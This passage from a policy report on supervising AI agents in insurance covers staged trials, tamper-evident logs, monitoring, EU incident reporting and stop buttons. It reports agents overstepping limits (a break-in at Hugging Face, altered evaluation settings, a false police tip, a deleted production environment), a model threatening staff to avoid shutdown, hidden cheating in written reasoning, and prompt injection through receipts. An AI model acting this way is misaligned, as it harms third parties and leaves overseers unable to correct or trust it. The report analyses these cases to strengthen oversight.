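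A regulated firm and its senior managers stay responsible for an agent even if another company built it. They should be able to show that they understand how autonomous the agent is, what risks it creates and which controls would work in real time and under stress. A technology company may itself need authorisation if its agent provides payment services or financial advice, whatever the company calls its business. Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) notes that whether a company needs authorisation can change as its product gains new functions.

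Firms should also prepare for customers who use their own agents. If a customer's agent filed a spoiled-food claim, the insurer would have to recognise that it was dealing with an agent and establish what the customer had consented to and what the agent was allowed to do. The FCA also asks firms to consider whether to accept payments that an agent instructs, and who would be liable.

In separate guidance, the FCA tells consumers that they can approve each transaction or let an agent act within preset limits. *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (O'Hanlon, 2026) likewise reports that the regulator wants clear limits on agents. A related suggestion from the DRCF's talks with firms was to release an agent's capabilities in steps and monitor them in real time (DRCF, 2026). The FCA plans a "policy sprint" with firms and technology providers to do further work on agents. A standard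 trial with quantitative measures would be a useful result.

### A staged trial for the claims agent

Such a trial could give the claims agent more freedom in three stages. Here a serious error means a wrong payment or refusal, a disclosure of someone's data, or any action outside the agent's permissions. The numbers are illustrative.

| Stage | What the agent may do | Condition for moving on | Condition for stopping |
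|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | Recommend a decision, with no access to the payment tool | 299 claims without a serious error | Any attempt to get round its permissions |
| Payment with approval | Prepare payments of up to €500 for an employee to approve | 2,995 claims without a serious error, and employees catch all of 59 planted errors | Any disclosure of data, or a payment without approval |
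| Payment without approval | Pay up to €500 a claim and €10,000 a day in total | The trial ends after 2,995 claims with at most one serious error | Any breach of a limit, or a second serious error |

At the advice stage, the employee should decide each claim before seeing the agent's recommendation. Otherwise the employee will agree with the agent too often, because people tend to accept suggestions that look reasonable. As in laboratory testing, 299 claims without an error are evidence of an error rate below 1 in 100 only if the claims are independent.

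An employee's approval protects customers only if the employee reads the claims. The insurer can check this by planting wrong proposals among the real ones and blocking the payment if anyone approves them. If the insurer plants 59 and employees catch them all, they probably miss fewer than 1 in 20. A second employee also has to recheck every real decision, since an error that nobody notices would count as a success. At five minutes a claim, rechecking 2,995 claims takes about 250 hours.

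The supervisor should limit how often the insurer can restart the count. An agent that fails on 1 claim in 1,000 has a 5 per cent chance of passing the second stage's error count by luck, and over ten attempts that chance rises to 40 per cent, even if nobody has improved the agent. A restart should therefore require a documented change to the agent, and a third failure should end the trial.

In the last stage, the first serious error should pause payments until the insurer finds the cause. A second should return the agent to making payments only with approval. An agent that fails on one claim in 1,000 would go back in about 80 per cent of trials, while one that fails a tenth as often would go back in fewer than 4 per cent.

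An insurer with 50 suitable claims a day could finish one of the longer stages in 60 days. An insurer with ten a day would need 300 days, which is longer than the six months of an FCA cohort. In six months it would receive about 1,800 claims, enough to rule out a failure rate above roughly 1 in 600. It could then lower the payment limit to €300, so that the highest expected loss from wrong payments would be 50 cents a claim, the same as with a €500 limit and a failure rate of 1 in 1,000.

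The timing of a trial matters as well as the number of claims it covers. Claims from a single storm are not independent, and a trial that runs only in summer may miss the storms. Fraudsters are also likely to wait until the agent can pay without approval, because they gain little while an employee checks every claim. The agent's record may therefore look best just before that change, so attack tests need to continue through every stage.

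The insurer should file the plan, including the definition of a serious error, with the supervisor before the first claim. Someone at the authority who did not help design the trial should decide whether the agent moves on to the next stage. The authority should then publish the counts for each stage, even if it withholds the insurer's name and even if the agent never got past giving advice. A pass should apply only to the model, instructions, tools and limits that the insurer tested. If the laboratory replaces the model a month later, the agent should again need approval for its payments.

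## Keeping records of agents and monitoring them in use

Suppose the claims agent has been paying claims without approval for six weeks when a customer complains. It refused her claim for spoiled food, while her neighbour got €250 after the same power cut. The insurer has a copy of the refusal letter, but the agent wrote it, and the letter doesn't show what the agent read, which model it ran on, or whether someone had changed its instructions that week. The supervisor can establish those facts only if the insurer recorded them at the time.

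### A record of one claim

To reconstruct what an agent did, a supervisor needs to know who authorised it, under what identity it acted, which versions of the model and tools it used, what its permissions were, what steps it took and what effects they had. A short record of the neighbour's claim might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Authority | Customer's request, 09:14; head of claims' standing approval for automatic payments |
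| Agent identity | Claims agent 07, run 5521 |
| Versions | Model 4.2, instructions 18, payment tool 3.1 |
| Permissions | Read this policy; pay up to €500 to the account named in it; expires 09:29 |
| Trajectory | Read policy (food covered); checked power cut (confirmed); compared receipt (no match with earlier claims); requested €250 |
| Controls | Payment tool confirmed amount and account; no employee approval required |
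| Effects | Bank transferred €250 at 09:15; agent sent letter at 09:16 |

Two industry coalitions have asked NIST for logs that separate what a human intended from what the agent did, Kotz reports in *Cybersecurity Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI*. Here the customer asked for compensation and the head of claims allowed automatic payments, but neither chose the amount. The version numbers let an investigator rerun the claim on the same set-up, although the agent may act differently the second time. The entry for the transfer should come from the bank, because an agent can report a payment as made when it failed.

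The insurer also has to show that nobody has edited the record since. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper from NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), ask how agents can keep tamper-proof logs. One established technique uses hashes, which are short codes computed from data that change if the data changes. In a hash chain, each log entry contains the hash of the previous entry, so rewriting one entry breaks the link to the next. The insurer could still rewrite an entry and recompute all the later hashes, but if it deposited the latest hash with the supervisor every night, the supervisor could detect this without receiving any customer data. A hash chain does not help if an entry was false when it was first written.

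Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, and providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. These duties don't apply to the claims agent because it is not high-risk. The technical detail for high-risk systems is unfinished. Nannini and colleagues list a draft European standard on logging, transparency and human oversight, which was still a confidential working document in early 2026. They also list a separate draft on AI system logging.

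### Identity and delegated permission

The quickest way to connect an agent to a firm's systems is often to give it an employee's login. The log then shows the employee opening the policy and making the payment, so nobody can tell afterwards whether the employee or the agent did it. NIST's August 2026 blog post *Back to the Future*, which draws on comments on the concept paper, describes sharing logins in this way as common and recommends giving each agent its own identifier and credentials, tied to the person or system operating it.

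Long-lived access keys cause a related problem. Anyone who obtains such a key can use it, and it often opens everything a service offers. A safer arrangement for the claims agent could work like this:

1. The insurer registers the agent under its own identity and names an employee who is responsible for it.
2. When a claim arrives, an authorisation server issues a digital token that lists the agent, the claim and the permitted actions. The token expires after 15 minutes.
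3. The agent presents the token with each request and proves that it is the rightful holder.
4. The policy database and the payment tool check the token before acting, and log the result.
5. If the agent passes work to a second agent, that agent receives a token with narrower permissions.

Much of this is possible with OAuth 2.0, a widely used standard that lets an application use part of someone's account without knowing the password. Engineers are still developing specifications for how one agent can pass narrower permissions to another.

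In February 2026 NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) made agent identity one of its research subjects. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses. In September NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting access tokens, and in October *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continued the blog series. The project's web page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, summarises the comments but does not yet include the centre's planned practice guide. (SI stands for "super intelligence", the term the page now uses for AI.) Supervisors can ask firms for separate identities, narrow permissions and short-lived tokens before the guide is published.

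The guide may not help with customers' own agents, however, because the concept paper concentrates on agents inside an enterprise and leaves out external agents from untrusted sources. Britain's FCA wants insurers to prepare for those external agents. If a customer gives her agent her password, the insurer may be unable to tell the agent from her. NIST says work on credentials that would link an agent to its user is still in its early phases. A white paper on agent identity (South, 2025) likewise treats delegated authority as one of the complex long-term questions that highly autonomous agents raise.

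A valid identity also does not prove that an action was proper. If hidden text in a receipt tricks the claims agent into paying for an invented loss, the agent still uses its own token and stays within its limit. According to official guidance described by Enterprise Security Tech, a compromised agent with excessive permissions can approve payments and still look legitimate in the audit log. The insurer therefore has to monitor how the agent uses its permissions as well as whether it has them.

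### What practitioners find hard to monitor

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by CAISI as NIST AI 800-4, collects the problems that practitioners meet in post-deployment monitoring, which means measuring a system once it is in use. It draws on 87 papers and three workshops held in April and May 2025, one with 33 federal staff, one with 26 outside experts and the largest with 157 people. Two reviewers sorted the participants' remarks by theme, and the team sorted excerpts from the papers in the same way. This produced six categories of monitoring, which the table applies to the claims agent.

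| Category | Question for the claims agent |
|---|---|
| Functionality | Does it still pay valid claims and refuse invalid ones? |
| Operational | Do the database and the payment tool respond on the day of a storm? |
| Human factors | Do customers understand its refusals, and do employees read its alerts? |
| Security | Are doctored receipts getting through? |
| Compliance | Does it follow data protection and transparency rules? |
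| Large-scale impacts | Do wrongful refusals fall mostly on particular groups? |

This method is good for collecting problems, but it cannot show how common or serious they are. CAISI invited the participants in the two smaller workshops, and the search for papers started from a few that its own experts had suggested. The search covered only papers released by June 2025, so it misses the past year and a half of work on agents. Even so, human factors took up a larger share of the workshop remarks than of the papers, which suggests to Rao and colleagues that researchers have neglected the subject.

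Several of the gaps are worse for agents than for chatbots. Participants had trouble combining logs from distributed systems, and an agent's work leaves records in many places. For the claims agent, the laboratory has a log of the calls to the model, the insurer has a log of the database queries, and the bank has a record of the transfer. If every firm copied the same run number into its log, a supervisor could combine the records. This would require an agreement between the firms more than new technology.

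Other gaps need research. Agents that behave differently when they expect to be checked are a problem in use as well as in tests. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the findings, lists methods for detecting deception as underexplored. Participants also wanted to know how far a measurement may deviate before someone should act, and what to do then.

### Keeping enough without keeping everything

A complete trajectory can reveal a lot about a customer. A supermarket receipt may include medicines as well as frozen food, and the description of a loss may mention an illness or an absence from home. Removing the customer's name does not solve this. Rao and colleagues cite research showing that timestamps and details of an agent's activity can help outsiders identify its user. They also note that logs may contain personal data that a firm cannot legally share without consent.

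Deleting the details quickly would protect privacy but might make a later complaint impossible to resolve. If the agent misread a receipt, an investigator would need to see the image. I would not treat all parts of the record alike.

The insurer could keep the compact record, with a code in place of the customer's name, for as long as the customer can dispute the decision. It could delete most receipt images much sooner, keeping those from refused or flagged claims and a random sample of the rest. Employees and supervisors would have to give a reason to open an image, and the system would log each time they did.

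The insurer needs the sample because it could never check what its monitor had missed if it kept only flagged cases. For health claims, it would need to keep records for shorter periods and take a smaller sample, which would give weaker evidence about errors.

### Detecting drift

Drift is a change in an agent's inputs or behaviour after launch. Customers might start sending screenshots instead of photographed receipts, or the agent might begin to refuse claims that it used to pay. To detect drift, the insurer needs baseline figures from the live trial, such as the refusal rate, the average payment and the number of tool calls per claim. It then compares each week's figures with the baseline.

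If the agent normally refuses 10 per cent of claims and handles 1,000 a week, the weekly rate will fall outside the range of about 8 to 12 per cent one week in 20 by chance alone. With alarms set at those limits, an insurer tracking 20 such measurements would get about one false alarm a week. Widening the limits to three standard errors, here about 7.2 and 12.8 per cent, would reduce that to about three a year.

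Wide limits are slow to reveal gradual change. If the underlying refusal rate rose by a tenth of a percentage point each week, it would take more than six months to pass 12.8 per cent. A cumulative-sum chart detects the change sooner because it adds up small weekly deviations in the same direction and raises an alarm when the total gets too large.

An alarm does not show what caused it. After a storm, for example, more customers may claim for things their policies exclude, and the agent would be right to refuse more claims. To check whether the agent itself has changed, the insurer can rerun a fixed set of old claims every week. Because those claims stay the same, a change in the results beyond normal variation suggests a change in the agent or its tools. The insurer can then narrow down the cause by checking the record for the dates of new model, instruction and tool versions.

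The refusal rate can also stay at 10 per cent while the agent starts refusing the wrong people. The insurer could detect this only by comparing the agent's decisions with correct ones, and Rao and colleagues cite research that correct answers are often late, expensive or unavailable after deployment. An employee can usually determine the correct decision on a spoiled-food claim in about five minutes. Even so, the insurer would have to check about 1,000 decisions, which would take about 83 hours, to have an 80 per cent chance of noticing that the error rate had doubled from 1 to 2 per cent.

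Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent with untraceable drift cannot currently meet the AI Act's essential requirements. Better records would make some drift traceable, but legislators still have to decide when drift should trigger a new assessment.

### Ten harmful actions in a million

Drift measurements describe the agent's work as a whole. To catch individual harmful actions, firms use automated monitors that check each step and raise an alert if it looks suspicious. When harm is rare, even a monitor that seems accurate produces mostly false alarms.

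If ten of the claims agent's one million actions are harmful, a monitor that catches 90 per cent of them finds nine. If it also wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other 999,990, it raises about 10,000 false alerts. Employees therefore receive about 10,009 alerts, of which roughly one in 1,100 is real.

The share of alerts that are real is ps/(ps + (1 − p)f), where p is the share of actions that are harmful, s is the share of harmful actions that the monitor catches, and f is the share of harmless actions that it flags. Only f varies in the table, which assumes that each alert takes five minutes to review.

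| Harmless actions wrongly flagged | Total alerts | Share that are real | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,009 | 0.09% | 834 hours |
| 0.1% | 1,009 | 0.9% | 84 hours |
| 0.01% | 109 | 8% | 9 hours |
| 0.001% | 19 | 47% | 1.6 hours |

The workload depends mostly on the number of false alarms, and would barely change if the monitor caught all ten harmful actions instead of nine. A supervisor should ask a provider for the share of harmful actions the monitor catches, its false-alarm rate, and the number of alerts that employees actually review. A claim that the monitor is "99 per cent accurate" is almost useless, because a monitor that never raised an alert would be right about 99.999 per cent of these actions.

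### Sampling and escalation

A second monitor can sort the alerts before an employee sees them. If it keeps 90 per cent of the real alerts and 1 per cent of the false ones, about 108 alerts remain, eight of them real. This assumes the two monitors make independent mistakes. If the second monitor also flagged half of the first one's false alarms, employees would still have about 5,000 alerts to read.

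The insurer must also decide which alerts should stop the agent before it acts. With seven actions per claim, a monitor that wrongly flags 1 per cent of actions would hold up about one honest claim in 15 if every alert stopped the agent. The insurer would do better to hold only flagged actions that are hard to reverse, such as a payment to a new bank account, and review the other flagged actions within a day. It could pause all payments after several similar alerts in an hour, because they may come from one attacker repeating a trick that works. It would also send the supervisor incident reports on serious cases.

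Too many alerts can make human oversight worse. NIST warns that people who face constant approval requests learn to click "allow" by reflex. Employees who find one real problem in 1,100 alerts could easily develop the same habit.

Random sampling can include harmful actions that the monitor fails to detect, but it is a poor way to find rare harm. Employees would have to review about 259,000 of the million actions to have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of the ten harmful ones. Concentrating on risky actions works much better. If changes to bank details made up 20,000 of the actions and included eight of the harmful ones, checking a random 5,000 of those changes would give a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one harmful action. Checking 5,000 actions chosen from the whole million would give only a 5 per cent chance.

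The insurer still needs a small random sample to measure ordinary errors, and planted cases to measure what the monitor misses. If the monitor catches 90 of 100 planted frauds, its true detection rate for frauds of that kind is probably between about 83 and 94 per cent. The estimate does not cover kinds of fraud that nobody planted. In October 2026, outside testers reported gaps in the system that a leading AI company used to monitor its own agents, so a supervisor has good reason to want independent tests of monitors too.

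### Why written reasoning can mislead

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a monitor can search that text for signs of trouble. If the claims agent wrote that it would split a €700 payment to avoid the limit, the monitor could stop it before any money moved. Such monitoring is useful as long as the agent's intentions continue to appear in the text.

Training can make a model's written reasoning less reliable for monitoring. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI penalised a model in training when its written reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. The model learned to hide the intention but kept cheating. Someone who read only its reasoning would have concluded that it had improved. Rao and colleagues cite the same researchers' prediction that developers may have to accept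 slightly weaker models, or higher running costs, to keep agents open to monitoring.

The result may not carry over to every model or training method, but the penalty gave the model an incentive to hide the evidence, which is still a reason for caution. Workshop participants raised the same general problem with NIST as Goodhart's Law, the tendency of a measure to become unreliable once people use it as a target. A supervisor could cause this problem by rewarding providers for fewer suspicious passages in the written reasoning. It should ask whether any penalty in training applied to that reasoning, and treat the absence of such passages as weak evidence. As in testing, the recorded actions are better evidence.

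### What the supervisor should receive

Most of this information stays with the firms unless the supervisor has a way to get it. The main ways differ in speed and cost.

| Form of access | What the supervisor sees | Main weakness | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Periodic reports | Totals for payments, refusals, errors and alerts | They arrive late, and the firm may choose the definitions | Comparing many firms |
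| Access on request | Full records of particular cases | The supervisor has to know what to ask for | Complaints and spot checks |
| Continuous feed | Measurements or alerts soon after the event | High cost, privacy risks and too many alerts | Agents that could do serious harm quickly |

Article 21 of the AI Act already requires the provider of a high-risk system to give an authority the system's automatic logs on reasoned request, but only the logs that the provider controls. The software firm might therefore have little to hand over if the insurer held the records. For an agent outside the high-risk category, useful logs might not exist. A legal duty to keep a basic record for any agent that can move money would be a modest way to close this gap.

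The alarm calculation also applies to supervisors who receive a continuous feed. If 100 insurers each ran a million actions a year and passed on every alert, the authority would receive about a million alerts a year. Reading them at five minutes each would take about 52 full-time employees. The feed would also put sensitive data about many firms' customers in one place, where a single break-in could expose it.

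For the claims agent, a mixture would be cheaper and probably more informative. The insurer could send weekly totals automatically, without customer data, so that the supervisor could look for drift across the industry. It could also report error rates each quarter, using the supervisor's definitions. After each quarter, the supervisor could choose 50 claims at random and ask for the full records. If the insurer had reported an error rate of 1 per cent, five errors among the 50 would be very unlikely to occur by chance. The nightly hashes would show whether the insurer had altered any of those records after learning which claims the supervisor had picked.

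## Handling incidents and stopping an agent

Suppose the supervisor's random sample of 50 claims includes six valid ones that the claims agent refused, although the insurer had reported an error rate of 1 per cent. The agent is still running, so it is probably refusing more valid claims. Somebody has to stop or restrict it, find out what went wrong and pay the valid claims it refused. EU law sets deadlines for some of these steps, but mostly for other kinds of system.

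### Reporting deadlines

Providers of high-risk systems report serious incidents to the national market surveillance authority, or to the AI Office if it supervises the system. The European Commission's *Article 73* page gives the deadlines as they stand after the July amendment. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models report to the AI Office. The Act requires them to report "without undue delay" but sets no specific deadlines, which are in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025). Signing is voluntary. Gardhouse and colleagues count 24 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, while Meta has refused to sign.

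| What happened | Provider of a high-risk system | Provider of a model, under the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious incident that also breaks EU law across several member states | 2 days | No separate deadline |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | No separate deadline | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days | 10 days |
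| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days | 15 days |
| Follow-up | A complete report if the first was incomplete, with no fixed date | Updates at least every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolution |

The days run from when the firm becomes aware of the incident or, under the Code, of its model's involvement in it. If a model provider learned of a cybersecurity breach on 1 March, its first report would be due by 6 March and its first update by 3 April. If it resolved the incident on 1 May, the final report would be due by 30 June. The provider largely controls the final report's due date, because the Code treats an incident as resolved once the provider has adopted corrective measures.

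*Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a page from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, confirms that Article 73 does not apply yet, like the other duties for high-risk systems. The Code's signatories have no such grace period.

### Incidents that fall below the threshold

The Commission's guidance on Article 73 was due by 2 August 2025. A draft came out that September, with a reporting template (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) interprets the threshold narrowly, counting a breach of fundamental rights law as a serious incident only if it interferes significantly with those rights on a large scale. One of its examples is a tool that infers genetic predispositions from people's pharmacy purchases and raises their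 insurance premiums. A health-pricing agent that overcharged a single customer would probably not qualify.

Article 73 does not require incidents involving the claims agent to be reported, because the agent is not high-risk. Even if it were, its typical failures would fit the definition badly. The draft explains serious harm to property mainly as damage to objects, with a repair cost or loss of value above 5 per cent of the purchase price. This threshold is hard to apply to money sent to the wrong person, which has no purchase price.

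Other laws may fill part of this gap. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires financial firms to report major computer incidents to their own supervisors, and data protection law separately requires reports of personal data leaks. Because of DORA, an insurer that is the provider of a high-risk pricing agent would have to report only breaches of fundamental rights law under Article 73. A software firm that sold the same agent is not a financial firm, so it would presumably have to report every kind of serious incident. A supervisor comparing how many reports the two firms file would need to allow for this difference.

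### Containing the damage and keeping the evidence

The deployer of a high-risk system is often the first to notice a problem. It must immediately tell the provider, then any importer or distributor and the authority. In its draft, the Commission interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours. If the provider does not answer within 24 hours, the deployer takes over the provider's reporting duties.

Editing a misbehaving agent's instructions is usually the quickest repair, but it can destroy the evidence. Under Article 73, the provider must inform the authorities before it alters the system during an investigation in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes. In the draft, such alterations include software updates, configuration changes and modified log files. For the claims agent, a sensible order would be to withdraw its permission to pay or refuse claims, save a copy of its instructions,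 settings and logs, inform the supervisor, and only then repair it.

This rule binds the provider of the system, not the laboratory that supplies the model. If the laboratory replaced the model the following week, investigators could no longer rerun the disputed claims on the original. Inria's *Agentic AI: deployment, adoption and impacts* (2026), a policy paper from the French computing research institute, warns that unannounced model updates can invalidate previously accurate explanations. Insurers could protect themselves with a contract requiring the laboratory to keep old versions available for a fixed period.

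After receiving a report, the market surveillance authority has seven days to take appropriate measures. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* lists recalls, withdrawals and sales bans among them. Because the provider may by then have sent only an incomplete report and barely begun its investigation, a temporary restriction that the authority can lift later suits this stage better than a recall. Gardhouse and colleagues add that authorities can, in some circumstances, ask other companies to cut off the connection through which customers reach an AI system. For an agent that runs on a remote model, this could work faster than an order to an uncooperative provider. If the incident involves a general-purpose model, the Commission decides whether to intervene.

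### What happens to the findings

The provider of a high-risk system must investigate an incident, assess the risk and take corrective action. But as Gardhouse and colleagues point out, nothing specifically requires it to report the results. Article 73 requires a report on the incident, and the provider can complete that report before it finishes investigating. The Code is stricter because it requires a model provider's final report to include a root cause analysis, with the inputs that led to the harmful output and any safeguards that failed.

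An authority can still ask for the findings, because the provider has to cooperate with it. The gap therefore matters less to a supervisor already investigating than to everyone else. For example, if the software firm traced the refusals to one sentence in the agent's instructions, the other insurers using the agent might never find out.

The customers also need a remedy. The AI Act gives them no right to sue, although they can complain to a market surveillance authority and may have claims under other laws. For the claims agent, the best remedy is for the insurer to recheck every refusal since the fault began. If there were 1,200 refusals in six weeks, rechecking them at five minutes each would take employees about 100 hours. Waiting for complaints would cost less, but the insurer would miss every customer who didn't complain because they believed the refusal letter.

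### Finding a cause across three firms

Suppose the refusals began in a week when three things changed. The laboratory updated the model on Monday, the software firm reworded the agent's instructions on Tuesday, and the insurer recoded some of its policies on Wednesday. Each has an old and a new version, which makes eight combinations. An investigator could run 200 disputed claims through all eight for $8,000, at the $5 a run assumed earlier. The investigator might find that the refusals appear only when the new model works with the new instructions. The laboratory and the software firm could then each say truthfully that its own change was harmless with the other's old version.

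The experiment costs little, but none of the three firms can run it alone, because the laboratory has the old model, the software firm has the old instructions and the insurer has the policy data. According to Inria, the cause is even harder to find if an agent has a long-term memory, because investigators may be unable to reconstruct the past context that shaped a decision.

The Commission's draft treats a malfunction as a cause if the harm would not have occurred without it, or probably would not have. Both changes in the example meet that test. The test works less well if either change alone would have produced the refusals, because reversing only the model update or restoring only the old instructions would not stop them. Applied strictly to each change, the test would then treat neither as a cause and clear both firms.

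The provider of a high-risk system has to report even if it blames the model, because Article 73 concerns the link between the harm and the AI system as a whole. Whether the model is at fault matters much more when the supervisor decides who must repair the fault. The draft also excludes harm that results from unexpected errors by users. If the insurer had typed a payment limit of €5,000 instead of €500, the software firm could argue that its system did not cause the resulting losses. The insurer would answer that a payment tool should query such a change.

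### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), by the independent evaluator METR, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored.

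A supervisor should therefore test isolation rather than accept a description of it. It should also check that a stop command reaches every agent in a job, since halting one agent out of 700 would have achieved very little. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195* (2026) quotes OpenAI's account of another episode, on 19 July, in which five agents built on others' work to run commands on OpenAI's research computers. They changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code, which is a good reason to keep logs where agents cannot write to them.

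The Code's five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches fits this case well, and its reporting commitment covers "the entire model lifecycle", which seems to include testing. Legal experts were unsure whether the AI Act itself covers unreleased models. Neither Article 73 nor the Code's incident commitment requires a firm to notify an organisation that its agents have attacked, even though that organisation may have the most urgent need to act. In the United States, California sued OpenAI on 16 November, four months after the attack, alleging that it was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). The lawsuit may secure a remedy, but it came too late to help contain the attack.

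### A false tip to the police

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) reports that Claude took unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal work. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

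In July, the model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026) reports that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

The AI Act's reporting deadlines start when a firm becomes aware of an incident, so they would not have shortened the time Anthropic took to notice. A firm with poor monitoring can take two months to discover a problem and still report it on time. A supervisor could measure detection time by having the firm plant a harmless forbidden action and recording how long its staff take to find it.

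The false tip probably wasn't a serious incident in the Act's sense either, because nobody died and nothing of value was damaged. Under the Code, firms are expected to provide information on near misses only where they form a pattern connected to a serious incident. But an agent that contacts the police without authorisation has a weakness that could do harm elsewhere. Short, confidential reports of such cases would give supervisors earlier warning and take firms little effort.

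Cutting off the internet was a blunt measure, but it did not require Anthropic to predict what Claude would do next. The drawback is that tests without live websites are less realistic and easier for a model to recognise as tests.

### What a stop button needs

A stop button works only if someone can specify when to press it, a person or program has time to act, and the system has a safe state to return to. The claims agent only partly meets these conditions.

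Some triggers are easy to specify, such as a second payment on the same claim or a payment to an account that the policy does not name. Anthropic's experience suggests that an attempt to get round a restriction is also a good trigger. But a payment made because the agent misread an exclusion looks like any other payment. Gardhouse and colleagues note more generally that an emergency stop requires someone to anticipate the triggering events, which is often impossible when an agent is in a new situation.

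The second condition fails for any single claim. In the neighbour's case, the customer's request arrived at 09:14 and the bank transferred the money at 09:15. An employee who noticed a mistake at 09:16 could prevent the next payment but not that one.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) reports that a central system can halt a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order, a rare public figure for how fast a stop can work. That is fast enough for many purposes, but the 35 seconds run from the order, not from the harmful action. If 700 agents each made a tool call every two seconds, they would make about 12,000 more calls in that time. The figure also describes OpenAI's own jobs, not an agent that a customer has connected to a payment system.

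The third condition is hardest to meet once a payment has been sent. Stopping the agent does not bring the money back, and it may create new problems. Suppose the agent halts after the bank transfers €250 but before the agent logs the payment. An employee who takes over the claim sees no record of the payment and pays the customer again. A safe state for this agent therefore requires setting up, in advance, a payment tool that blocks a second payment with the same claim number, a hold on pending payments, and a list of unfinished claims that shows employees the bank's own record of what it has paid.

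Some actions leave no safe state. Gardhouse and Oueslati cite a December 2025 incident in which Amazon's coding agent Kiro deleted a live production environment, causing a 13-hour regional outage. Stopping the agent after the deletion would not have restored the environment.

An agent may also interfere with attempts to stop it. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an Anthropic experiment in which Claude read in a simulated company's emails that managers planned to shut it down, and threatened to reveal personal information unless they cancelled the plan. The setting was artificial, but the result is a good reason to keep the stop control, and the permission to change it, out of the agent's reach. Inria also recommends regularly testing intervention procedures and operators' readiness to use them. An insurer could rehearse a stop twice a year with a few live claims in progress.

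### Four controls on a bad day

If the claims agent makes two payments a minute on the day of a storm, averaging €250 each, and a fault makes every one of them wrong, the insurer loses €500 a minute. The table shows the loss under four controls, depending on how long the fault goes unnoticed. It leaves out the roughly €300 that would be lost during a 35-second halt.

| Control | Noticed after 1 hour | Noticed after 24 hours |
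|---|---|---|
| Automatic halt only | €30,000 | €720,000 |
| Spending limit of €10,000 a day | €10,000 | €10,000 |
| Two-hour delay, during which the insurer can cancel a payment | €0 | €660,000 |
| Employee approval that catches 95% of wrong payments | €1,500 | €36,000 |

An automatic halt works only as well as the monitor that triggers it. Cutting the time to stop the agent from 35 seconds to 5 would save €250, while detecting the fault an hour sooner would save €30,000. Supervisors should therefore ask firms about detection times at least as often as they ask about stopping times.

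The spending limit is the only control in the table that works when nobody notices a problem. But it can also stop valid payments on a busy day. If honest claims came in at the same rate, the agent would reach the limit after 20 minutes and the remaining claimants would have to wait. When that happens, the insurer could let a manager raise the limit after checking a sample of the day's payments, which takes a few minutes.

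A delay makes an irreversible action reversible and means the stop button can leave the system in a safe state. It protects the insurer fully if someone notices the problem within two hours, but hardly at all if noticing takes a day. Approval by employees performs well in theory, but at five minutes a claim it would take ten people working without a break. The 95 per cent figure would also fall if they were tired or had stopped reading the claims.

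None of these payment controls helps customers whose claims the agent wrongly refused. Refusing a claim costs the insurer nothing at the time, so it won't trigger a spending limit.

### Who has to do the overseeing

The European Commission's *Article 14* page contains the Act's main rule on human oversight. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can understand them, disregard or reverse their output, and interrupt them with a "stop" button that brings the system to "a halt in a safe state". Providers can build oversight measures into the system or specify them for the deployer to carry out.

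Deployers have lighter duties than providers. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, they must follow the instructions for use, assign oversight to competent people with enough authority and support, and monitor the system. They must suspend use if they have reason to think that following the instructions may create a risk. Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that providers have to design for oversight, while deployers do not have to put the specified measures into practice.

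That may go slightly too far. A provider's instructions could say that an employee with access to the stop button must be on duty whenever the agent makes payments, and an insurer that ignored this would not be following them. But the strength of the duty depends on what the provider chooses to write, and a software firm that sells its agent mainly as a way to save labour has little reason to demand more staff. Article 26 also leaves deployers free to organise their own oversight resources, and it treats financial firms as meeting the monitoring duty if they comply with the internal governance rules in financial services law.

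Article 14 is more specific about remote biometric identification, where it generally requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before the deployer acts on it. No similar rule exists for agents that move money or delete data. Gardhouse and Oueslati also criticise Article 14 for treating oversight as a matter of human attention, when controlling an agent depends on technical tools such as automated logs and detection of unusual behaviour. The Code lists loss of control as a risk but does not cover emergency stops for agents.

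### Doubts about approving every decision

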